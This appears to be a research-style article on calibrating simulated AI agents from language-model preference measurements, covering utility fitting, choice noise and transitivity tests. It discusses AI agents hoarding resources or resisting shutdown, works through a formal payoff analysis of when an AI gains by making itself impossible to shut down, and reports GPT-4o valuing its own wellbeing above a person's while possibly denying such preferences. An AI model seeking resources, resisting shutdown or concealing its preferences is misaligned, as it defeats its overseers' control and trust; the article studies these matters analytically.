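# Calibrating simulated AI agents against the measured preference coherence of language models

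## Simulated agents and the parameters they need

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that models each member of a population as a simple decision-maker, lets these agents act and react over a series of time steps, and records what the population does as a whole. Economists, epidemiologists and ecologists use such programs when a result depends on many individuals responding to one another. In a famous early example from around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of household on a grid, where each household moved if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The two kinds separated sharply, even when every household would have been content if about a third of its neighbours were like itself.

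Simulated agents need nearly the same ingredients in every field. Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, lists a state for each individual (age and disease status in an epidemic model, an account balance in a market), the information it receives from its neighbours, an environment that also changes, and a behaviour rule that turns all of this into an action. Chopra also warns that "agent" in this field means a computational stand-in for a real individual, whereas an "AI agent" is a system that carries out tasks for a user. Simulations of AI risk involve both meanings, because the simulated agent stands in for an AI agent.

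Simulations of AI agents usually concern alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, for instance by hoarding resources or resisting shutdown. Waiting for real failures is a poor way to study them, and some arise only when several systems interact, which is the subject of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Modellers therefore build simulated agents and specify what each one values and how strongly, in numbers that they usually make up. But many current AI agents run on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and researchers can give a language model thousands of choices and record its answers. In principle, modellers could use these measurements to set the numbers.

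### Preferences and utilities in a three-option example

Suppose an AI system works in rounds. In each round, it either gathers resources beyond what its task needs, such as money or computing power (R), finishes its task (F), or hands control back to the person in charge (H). These options have the values 2, 1 and 0, respectively, which are invented for illustration.

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. If the system takes R whenever the choice is between R and F, it prefers R to F. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, a study of the values of language models, set out the two conditions that make a collection of preferences coherent:

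- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A system that ranks R above F but has no ranking of H against either is incomplete. This differs from indifference, since a small bonus added to one side would settle a tie but need not settle a missing ranking.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers R to F and F to H, it also prefers R to H. A system that took H over R at this point would be going round in a circle.

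When both conditions hold for a finite set of outcomes, a utility function can represent the whole ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The values 2, 1 and 0 do this for R, F and H, but so do 100, 5 and −3. The ranking comes first and the numbers only represent it, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the founders of modern utility theory. U(R) = 2 therefore does not mean that the system gets two units of satisfaction from R.

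A fixed-objective agent is a simulated agent that always picks the option its one unchanging utility function ranks highest. In the example, it picks R in every round and never finishes the task or hands back control.

### Why modellers write utility maximizers

Part of the reason is theoretical. Much of the worry about powerful AI rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. An agent built to make paperclips and an agent built to cure a disease both do better if they keep running and have more resources. But predicting that an agent will take resources because they would help it requires an assumption about how agents choose. The usual one is expected utility maximization, which means the agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial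 agents pursue power by default?*, calls this the standard assumption in the AI safety literature but doubts a common argument for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents fit the description. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly calls a single utility function "the typical assumption" in work on shutdown.

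Simulated agents are also cheaper to run than language models. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies an imaginary economy of hops and barley farms that trade to make beer, then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expansion. In one version, a language model made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds, following a short written constitution for each farm. That version was slow and expensive, and its results depended on the wording of the prompts and the choice of language model, so Chassang also modeled the farmers as utility maximizers. Each of these farmers sends humans the share s of its beer that maximizes log(1 − s) + α log s, where α is the weight it puts on sharing. The solution is s = α/(1 + α), which can be computed without querying a language model. A farmer with α = 0 keeps everything, and a farmer with α = 1 gives away half.

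Chassang's comparison of the two versions suggests some of what the shortcut can miss. The first analysis, which assumed a very large population and rare mutants, predicted that farms would resist selfish invaders if they shared with humans and refused to trade with anyone who did not follow the same rules. In the language-model runs, these farms stayed aligned longer than the alternatives, but over the last twenty rounds the alignment rate was down to about 6% whichever constitution the farms had started with. A second analysis, with a finite population and recurring mutations, does produce the collapse, while still assuming fixed types with fixed preferences. A simulation can therefore go wrong for reasons that measuring individual agents' preferences would not reveal.

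### Choice sensitivity

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a simulation of one needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual rule is softmax, also known as the Boltzmann or logit rule:

P(i) = exp(λU(i)) / Σⱼ exp(λU(j))

The probability of option i is proportional to exp(λU(i)), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes this rule as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards. The parameter λ, the choice sensitivity, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in utility. Many papers write it as β, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls it the "rationality parameter". At λ = 0 every option is equally likely. As λ goes to infinity, the probability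 of choosing the best option approaches one, so the fixed-objective agent is a limiting case.

For the invented utilities 2, 1 and 0 the rule gives:

| λ | P(R) | P(F) | P(H) | Chance of at least one H in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 98% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 61% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| infinity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

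The utilities are the same in every row. If one H is enough for a person to regain control, λ affects the outcome at least as much as the ranking does. A modeller who writes a fixed-objective agent has set λ to infinity, perhaps without realizing it.

As Pitis points out, choice data identify only the product of λ and the scale of the utilities. Utilities of 20, 10 and 0 with λ = 0.1 give the same behaviour as 2, 1 and 0 with λ = 1, so a λ taken from published measurements is meaningless without the units of utility used to estimate it. The gaps between utilities also affect a softmax agent's choices. Replacing 2, 1 and 0 with 100, 5 and −3 changes its behaviour a great deal, though it would make no difference to a fixed-objective agent.

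### Discount rate

Extra resources tend to bring benefits later, so the agent also needs a discount rate (k), which sets how fast the value of a reward falls with delay. In the hyperbolic form, value = amount / (1 + k × delay). If the 2 units from R arrived after a delay and the 1 unit from F came at once, then with k = 0.1 per round, R would be worth more than F for delays under ten rounds and less for longer ones.

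Formal models of AI risk often use a discount factor γ instead, multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. The value of γ can determine whether an AI gains by taking over, even when its goal stays the same. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward r at every step, faces a probability p of shutdown at every step, and can incur a one-off cost C to make itself impossible to shut down. Staying under human control is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). Taking over is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C, because the step spent on the takeover earns nothing. With p = 1% and γ = 0.99, these values are about 50r and 99r − C, so the AI gains by taking over if C is less than about 49r. With the same p and γ = 0.9, they are about 9.2r and 9r − C, so the AI does better under human control even if C is zero.

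### Context effects

A context effect is a change in choice that comes from wording, option order, menu or framing while the outcomes stay the same. Softmax alone has no parameter for context effects. Under it, the odds of R against F depend only on the gap between their utilities, whatever else is on the menu, a property called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". As a result, if the modeller splits R into two nearly identical entries, such as renting computers from one supplier or from another, then at λ = 1 the total probability of gathering resources rises from 66.5% to 79.9%, and that of handing back control falls from 9.0% to 5.4%. The simulated agent looks greedier only because the modeller listed the options differently. Pitis describes a similar case with eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another, where softmax puts about 91% of the probability on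 the paraphrases.

So context needs a rule of its own, and Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, show the form it can take. They fit language models' moves in games with a utility function, a choice sensitivity and a discount factor, and then add three further parameters. One is a bias towards or against repeating the previous action, which enters the exponent next to λU(i). Another is the probability of looking only one step ahead. The third is a lapse rate, the share of choices that the model makes at random without regard to value. A bias towards whichever option comes first in the list could enter in the same way as the repetition bias:

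P(i) ∝ exp(λU(i) + b × first(i))

where first(i) is 1 for the option at the top of the list and 0 for the rest. Abels and colleagues include these extras because a modeller who assumes perfect maximization will mistake errors of reasoning for preferences. A player who contributes little to a common fund may care little about the others, but may also plan badly or discount the future heavily.

### Calibration, validation and prediction

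Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters from measurements of the system it represents. Validation means checking whether the calibrated simulation matches data that the modeller did not use to set those parameters, such as held-out behaviour. A simulation that has been calibrated successfully can still fail validation because, as Chopra notes, several sets of parameter values may be compatible with the same data.

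In the three-option example, a real system might pick R in half of all rounds, with no record of what it picked in the others. Both a softmax agent with λ = 0.48 and a fixed-objective agent with a lapse rate of 75% fit this data. The lapsing agent picks R in a quarter of rounds by following its objective and in another quarter by choosing at random. If the utility of R rises from 2 to 4, the softmax agent picks R 72% of the time, while the lapsing agent still picks it 50% of the time. One further experiment would therefore distinguish two models that fit the calibration data equally well.

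These two agents differ in structure, so the problem is harder than finding the right number. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) describes a circular problem in which calibration assumes that the model's structure is adequate, but one can judge the structure only with particular parameter values in place. Putting a language model inside each simulated agent does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of such simulations, found that the field had not dealt adequately with validation, and argued that language models may make validation harder because they are opaque.

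Some simulations need no calibration because they only work out what follows from an assumption. Schelling's household model showed that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not what caused it in any actual city. Similarly, Saklakov's formulas give the conditions under which an agent will escape shutdown, if it maximizes discounted reward and can escape at cost C. An error in the algebra could undermine such a result, but data about language models could not, and the result is no evidence that real systems satisfy the assumptions. A simulation used for prediction, by contrast, must match facts about a real system that the modeller did not already know. The fixed-objective agent can be used in either way, and readers can easily confuse the two. It is true by construction that an agent that ranks R first and never errs will never hand back control, but the claim that a particular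 language model will never do so is a forecast, which a single H would refute.

For forecasts of the second sort, researchers can use several kinds of measurement. To recover a ranking, they ask a language model to choose between two described outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and fit an elicited utility to each outcome; Mazeika and colleagues did so with 500 outcomes. To measure preference coherence, or how well the choices fit one consistent ranking, researchers count how often choices among three options form a cycle. They also look for money pumps and Dutch books, which are sequences of trades or sets of bets that leave an inconsistent agent certain to lose. Games with varying payoffs can inform estimates of choice sensitivity, rewording a question or swapping the order of its options can reveal context effects, and choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later can inform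 the discount rate. Comparisons of smaller and larger models can guide assumptions about future systems. The usefulness of all these measurements depends on how well the preferences a model expresses in tests match what it does in other tasks, so researchers also compare the two.

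## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

To replace the invented utilities in the three-option example with measured ones, a modeller has to derive numbers from a language model's text output. Mazeika and colleagues published a method for this in February 2025 and applied it to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama. Much stronger models now exist, but researchers still use the method.

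### Collecting the choices

The method starts with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some are about "you", such as "You receive a kayak", and others are about the wider world, such as an asteroid strike, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. For each question, the researchers present two outcomes as Option A and Option B, describe them as observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model must reply with a single letter.

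Mazeika and colleagues ask each question 20 times, ten times in each order, at temperature 1.0, the default setting for randomness in a model's output. They use both orders because some models favour one letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o writes A when it has no preference, because it still has to write something. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and across many models it markedly improved the fit on held-out pairs. A modeller could still mistake such a split for random choice, although the order of the options determined every answer.

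With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues instead selected 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They first had the model compare each outcome with two others chosen at random, and fitted provisional utilities to its answers. They then added up to 500 pairs at a time, refitting after every batch. They favoured pairs that had similar provisional utilities and few comparisons so far, since asking about outcomes with very different utilities would reveal little. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to a smaller set of 144 scenarios and could cover all 10,296 pairs, ten times each.

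### From choice shares to utilities

The next step is to fit a random utility model, in which each option's value is a fixed part plus a random part and the option with the highest total wins. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes two standard versions. One type of random part leads to the softmax rule. Normally distributed randomness leads to the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which is the one that Mazeika and colleagues use. Each outcome o has a utility

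U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

where μ is the average utility and σ is how much the utility varies from one answer to the next. The random parts of two outcomes are independent, so the difference between their utilities is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The fitting program adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones.

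Suppose a model prefers finishing its task (F) to handing back control (H) in 16 of 20 answers (80%), and σ is 1 for both. Since Φ(0.84) is 80%, the gap in means divided by √2 must be 0.84, so the gap is 1.19. The table gives the gap for other shares. The last column gives the choice sensitivity λ at which softmax would produce the same share from that gap.

| Answers for F | Share | Utility gap (σ = 1) | Matching λ |
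|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 2.33 | 1.27 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | no finite value | – |

If all 20 answers favour F, this pair alone cannot give a finite utility gap, and the estimate depends on how F and H compare with other outcomes. Otherwise, λ = 1.2 is a reasonable conversion, and λ ≈ 1.7 / √(σx² + σy²) is a good approximation for other values of σ.

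The approximation is poor for rare choices. At a gap of 5, the Thurstonian model gives the worse option a probability of about 0.02%, while softmax with λ = 1.2 gives it about 0.25%. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of picking the worse option at least once is 18% under the Thurstonian model and 92% under softmax. Twenty answers per pair are too few to show which is closer to the truth. So if a simulation's result depends on whether an agent ever hands back control, it may also depend on which model the modeller chose.

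The fitted means also cannot contain a cycle, even if the language model's choices do. If μx is above μy and μy is above μz, the formula always makes x more likely to be chosen than z. Circular choices can appear only as pairs that the fit predicts incorrectly, which is one reason to check its predictions.

### How well the fitted utilities predict choices

For this check, Mazeika and colleagues took randomly chosen pairs that they had kept out of the fitting and counted how often the language model picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility more often than the other. GPT-4o did so on 92.0% of the pairs, while a program that answered A or B at random scored 50.3% after the same procedure. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving on average 90.3% of its answers on a pair to the outcome it favoured. The random program's average was 58.7%, about what one would expect, since 20 random answers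 rarely split exactly in half. The method still works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% across seven of them.

These figures are good evidence that the models' answers follow a ranking. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between utilities, because accuracy counts a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction as equally correct if both favour the right outcome. A fit could therefore score well while implying a badly wrong λ. Random pairs from such a varied list also include many easy choices. A simulated agent choosing between two ways of finishing a task faces harder choices, which the same utilities would probably predict less accurately. A modeller could address both problems by holding out pairs that resemble the simulated choices and scoring the predicted probabilities as well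 as the predicted winners.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these activations, to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from its text alone. The probes predicted choices little better than chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit for one with 70 billion.

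This matters for simulation because the probe never processes the competing option. If it can still predict the choice, much of an outcome's value must be available before any comparison, as it would be in an agent with a utility function. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it to choose, researchers would have to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's choices changed.

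### Choices between gambles

A simulated agent often has to choose without knowing what will happen, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough for that. If gathering resources (R), F and H have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a coin flip between R and H is worth as much as F for certain. If the utilities are 4, 1 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the coin flip is worth 2, which is more than F. The Thurstonian fit estimates the gaps between utilities from how consistently the model picks one option over another, and these gaps may not describe how the model treats risk.

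Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries to test whether models maximize expected utility. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In others the model had to estimate the odds, for instance when it was told which party wins a future election but not which candidate. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The two would be equal for an expected utility maximizer.

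The difference was smaller in more capable models for both kinds of lottery, but it did not disappear. For lotteries with stated odds, the average errors were roughly 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. An error of 0.3 is harmless when one option is far better than the rest, but it can reverse a close decision between a gamble and a sure thing. A model might also have learned the textbook formula and applied it to the stated odds. The election-style lotteries partly address this concern because the model has to supply the probabilities itself.

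For a strong model, it seems reasonable to use the fitted means as approximate expected utilities. The modeller could add a random error of about the measured size to the value of each risky option and check whether the simulation's result still holds.

### Open-ended answers and the maximizing agent

Choosing between A and B is an artificial task, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions. For example, they asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. They computed the utilities of the possible answers separately and checked whether the model had named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. If there were ten paintings to choose from, random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the utilities do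 help predict free answers.

A fixed-objective agent with the same utilities would score 100% by construction, so it would answer almost four in ten questions differently from even the largest of these models. How a modeller should correct for this depends on why the real models sometimes choose against their utilities.

The model's choices may be noisy. In the three-option example, a softmax agent with λ = 0.78 picks its top option, R, in 60% of rounds, F in 27%, and H, which hands back control, in 13%. It therefore has a 74% chance of handing back control at least once in ten rounds. If the model chooses this way, an agent coded to maximize utility would always pick R and never hand back control, which may be the behaviour the simulation is about.

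But the misses could also come from errors in the fitted utilities. Perhaps the model names the same favourite painting every time, while the fit gives another painting a slightly higher utility. A maximizing agent would then be the right kind of agent, but with the wrong utilities. It might finish its task in every round instead of gathering resources, and lowering λ would be the wrong fix.

Free answers may also depend on factors that the paired questions leave out. For example, a famous painting is easier to recall than an obscure one, but the paired questions require no recall because they list both options.

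Asking each open question many times would help to separate these cases, because the answers would vary if the cause were noise and stay the same if the model had a firm favourite. The published score is one percentage per model, so it cannot distinguish them. It also counts the second-best painting as a miss equal to the worst. For these reasons, the 60% should not be used directly as an error rate in a simulation. It is more useful as a check on calibration. If a calibrated agent picks its top option 99% of the time in a free choice, its λ is probably too high for the models in this study.

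### Which numbers a simulation can use

The data identify the order of the outcomes and the gaps between their utilities relative to the noise, but not a zero point. *A simple model of choice* (2019), a statistics tutorial, gives an example in which a utility gap of 2 with unit noise leads to the better option being chosen 92% of the time, and adding 50 to both utilities changes nothing. The manual for the statistics program Stata likewise notes that only relative differences among utilities matter in a related family of choice models. A utility of −0.5 for some outcome therefore does not mean that the agent would give something up to avoid that outcome.

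The unit is a convention, as it is under softmax. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applies the same method to another list of 500 items, fixes σ at 1 for every item, so its utilities are in units of noise. This is convenient for simulation because one σ translates into one λ. The original fit gives each outcome its own σ, so λ differs from pair to pair. A modeller who copies the original means but uses a single λ assumes that the model is equally consistent about everything.

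A modeller could use the fitted means as the agent's utilities and the fitted variances as its noise, if both come from the same fit. Comparing these values between two language models is risky because, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, each model's utilities depend on its own assumptions about the current state of the world. A model that treats cancer as already cured may assign little utility to news of a cure, even though it places as much value on ending cancer as any other model does.

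The noise also depends on temperature, which the deployer can change. Suppose a model at temperature 1.0 answers F with 80% probability in both orders, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the fitted gap rises from 1.19 to about 2.2 if σ stays at 1. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities measured at different temperatures, but doubling every gap would leave a correlation unchanged. Their result therefore supports reusing the relative spacing of the utilities at another temperature, but not reusing λ.

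The fit also gives no utility for outcomes that were not in the comparisons. The modeller cannot get the utility of H by reversing the sign of the utility for "You stop an attempt to shut you down", which is on the original list and sounds close to the three-option example. Refusing to resist a shutdown and volunteering to hand back control are different outcomes, and the model might rank both below finishing the task. The modeller would have to describe R, F and H in words, add them to a list of other outcomes, and run the comparisons again. A probe could in principle estimate the utility of a new description without new questions, but its accuracy on outcomes unlike those in its training data would need separate testing.

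A single fitted utility function may not describe a system that behaves differently in different roles. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* notes that an average over several Thurstonian choosers need not be Thurstonian. If a company runs the same language model under many sets of instructions, and each set shifts the model's preferences, a simulation with several types of agent could fit the pooled choices better than one with a single average agent.

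### Exchange rates between lives

Some simulated decisions involve amounts, such as how much money an agent would give up to prevent a given harm. To compare amounts, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good X:

U(N units of X) = a ln(N) + b

Because the curve is logarithmic, each doubling of N adds the same utility. Setting the curves of two goods equal gives an exchange rate between them. If both have the same slope a, then N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). The curves often fit closely, and the researchers discarded those that did not.

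GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results drew much of the attention the paper received. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

The exponential in the formula makes these exchange rates sensitive to small changes. Suppose a model favours saving people in country 2 over the same number in country 1 in 16 of 20 answers, which gives a utility gap of 1.19 when σ = 1. The formula then values one life in country 2 at about eleven lives in country 1 if the slope a is 0.5, but at about three if a is 1. A simulation that uses such an exchange rate should therefore include the uncertainty in the slope.

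Critics have raised the more basic objection that the text of an outcome implies facts it does not state. News that doctors in Iceland saved ten people from malaria is good because ten people survived, but it is also alarming because malaria hardly ever occurs in Iceland. The same news from Nigeria implies nothing unusual. A model that prefers the Nigerian news may care equally about Icelanders and Nigerians, but under this method it would appear to value Nigerian lives more. The wording of the question encourages models to consider these implied facts, since it asks which implied state of the world is better and never says that saving one group means losing the other.

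Mazeika and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their outcomes as observations relative to an unstated baseline, list this as a limitation, and say that they found little distortion in practice. They think the method should measure preferences between implied states of the world. They add that a shared baseline would make different models easier to compare, but that would not fully answer the critics, who are concerned with how two groups are compared within one model. The choice of illness does make a difference, though. Fatal diseases such as cancer occur everywhere, so news that someone was saved from cancer implies less about the country than news that someone was saved from malaria.

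A direct test is to reword the question so that each option also states that the people in the other group die. The model can then no longer treat the options as unrelated pieces of news. With such wording, GPT-4o's rates between countries and between religions appear to move much closer to one for one. Defenders of the original rates can reply that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the model can assign them different utilities without contradiction. But the reworded question is the relevant one for a simulation, because an agent that allocates scarce medicine also determines who goes without.

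## Tests of transitivity

A fitted utility function always puts outcomes in a consistent order, even if the language model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so researchers also test the choices directly. A fixed-objective agent passes every test of transitivity, so a clear failure is evidence against representing a model as one. But the usual definition of transitivity assumes fixed preferences, and a language model may choose one option over another in 70% of its answers and do the opposite in the rest. Researchers have extended the definition to such cases in several ways, and whether a model passes can depend on which version they use.

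Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who meets her student Jim at whichever place is closest to where she is teaching that day. She has a complete ranking of the places on any given day, but the ranking changes as her teaching location changes. Over many days, her choices look circular because she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

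Bob's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He cannot be following a complete ranking every day, although his choices look more orderly. If he were, his ranking would put the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop on at least 80% of days, so he would pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

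### Definitions for random choices

The same percentages could describe a language model that chooses between gathering resources (R), finishing its task (F) and handing back control (H). Researchers commonly test such choices in four ways:

- *Cycle rate on single samples*: the researcher asks about each of the three pairs once and checks whether the answers form a cycle, such as R over F, F over H and H over R. The cycle rate is the share of triples for which they do.
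- *Cycle rate on majority choices*: the researcher asks about each pair many times and looks for cycles among the options that the model chose more often.
- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if the model chooses R over F at least half the time and F over H at least half the time, it must also choose R over H at least half the time. The same must hold however one relabels the options.
- *The mixture model*, also known as the general random utility model: every answer comes from some complete ranking, but the ranking can change between answers. For three options, this requires P(R over F) + P(F over H) − P(R over H) ≤ 1, again under any relabelling.

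Let p, q and r be the probabilities of choosing R over F, F over H and R over H. If the answers are independent, the chance of a cycle on single samples is

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r

A pure guesser can answer the three pairs in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so its cycle rate is 1/4, the baseline for judging any published rate on triples. The table compares the guesser with the two advisers and a softmax agent.

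| Chooser | R over F | F over H | R over H | Cycle rate (single samples) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax agent (utilities 2, 1, 0; λ = 1) | 73% | 73% | 88% | 13% | Pass | Pass |
| Pure guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | 25% | Pass | Fail |
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | Fail | Pass |

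The softmax agent has one unchanging utility function and still produces a cycle 13% of the time. Bob's adviser has a clear favourite in every pair but the same cycle rate as the guesser. The guesser has no preferences but passes both tests on probabilities, so a pass means little without evidence that the model is also decisive.

### Gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published sets of gambles designed to lead people into cyclic preferences. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and the last an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with three in between. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in probability, so a person may ignore the odds and choose the larger prize. When comparing the first gamble with the last, the same person may notice the difference in odds and choose the last.

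Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober's *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three of Tversky's sets of gambles and two later sets. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were Chat or Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to respond to users. The researchers wrote each question in six formats, for instance with the odds as a fraction or as a percentage, and collected 20 answers per pair of gambles for each model and format, or 60,000 in total.

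They then used a Bayes factor to compare each definition of transitivity with an unconstrained model that allows any choice probabilities. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unconstrained model. They counted a violation when it fell below 0.316, which means the data were more than three times as likely under the unconstrained model.

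Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors met this threshold, ten for the mixture model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from Chat or Instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from questions that gave the odds as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign, although the other formats described the same gambles.

Song and colleagues suspect that the further training made answers more variable, but the base models could also have passed by guessing, since choice probabilities near 50% easily satisfy the mixture model. Passing therefore doesn't show that the base models had more coherent preferences. Guessing would also help explain why the mixture model had the most support for the base models. With five gambles, that model allows only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, compared with 12% for weak stochastic transitivity, and a Bayes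 factor favors a more restrictive model if it still fits the data.

### Moral principles

A later study, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), used more recent models and found much less transitivity. The researchers presented pairs of one-sentence stories and asked which described the worse act. Each story violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The six groups of stories ranged from more to less severe, and the researchers presented each group in two orders, which made 12 sets of 21 pairs.

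They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Instead of asking repeatedly, they read off the probability that each model gave to answering "1" or "2". With five models and 12 vignette sets, they had 60 choice sets to test:

| Test | Choice sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One rank order, followed at least half the time in every pair (weak stochastic transitivity) | 36 of 60 |
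| One rank order, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rank orders (general random utility model) | 13 of 60 |

Of these tests, the 90% test best describes a fixed-objective agent, and GPT-5.2 accounts for six of its eight passes. DeepSeek followed a single order in nine of its 12 sets, but never decisively, so a simulated agent based on it would need a ranking with a lot of noise. Gemini and Llama 4 never passed the mixture test.

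A choice set fails if even one of its 35 triples violates the condition being tested, so these results look worse than a cycle rate would. If each of the 24 sets that failed weak stochastic transitivity contained only one cycle, the cycle rate would be 24 in 2,100 triples, or 1.1%. Only 0.24% of the possible choice patterns for seven options are transitive, so random choices would rarely pass. The models' choices were therefore highly structured, though usually not enough to produce a single decisive ranking.

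That structure depended heavily on the order in which the stories were presented. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. Swapping the stories changed the ranking of principles or the triples that violated transitivity in 26 combinations, and changed whether the model passed weak stochastic transitivity in eight. In one severity group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

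When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical. Gemini was among the four, even though none of its individual sets had passed the mixture test. Each of the four average rankings differed from every ranking that model produced in an individual set. If every set passes the mixture test, the average must pass too, but the average can also pass when individual sets fail. A modeller who copies an average ranking may therefore build an agent with more orderly preferences than the model shows in any actual conversation.

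Reasoning might change these results in either direction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning with Logic* that asking older models to reason before answering often made them less transitive. When DeepSeek's V2 chat model compared summaries, the share of five-item groups without a cycle fell from 93% to 79%. Developers now train models specifically to reason, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

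### Several rankings in one model

If one ranking does not fit, a modeller could give the agent several. The modeller can test whether this is necessary by checking a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a model that favours R over F and F over H to choose R over H at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Softmax with a single λ always satisfies this condition, because the utility gap between R and H is the largest of the three.

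Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. All seven violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than random error around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same.

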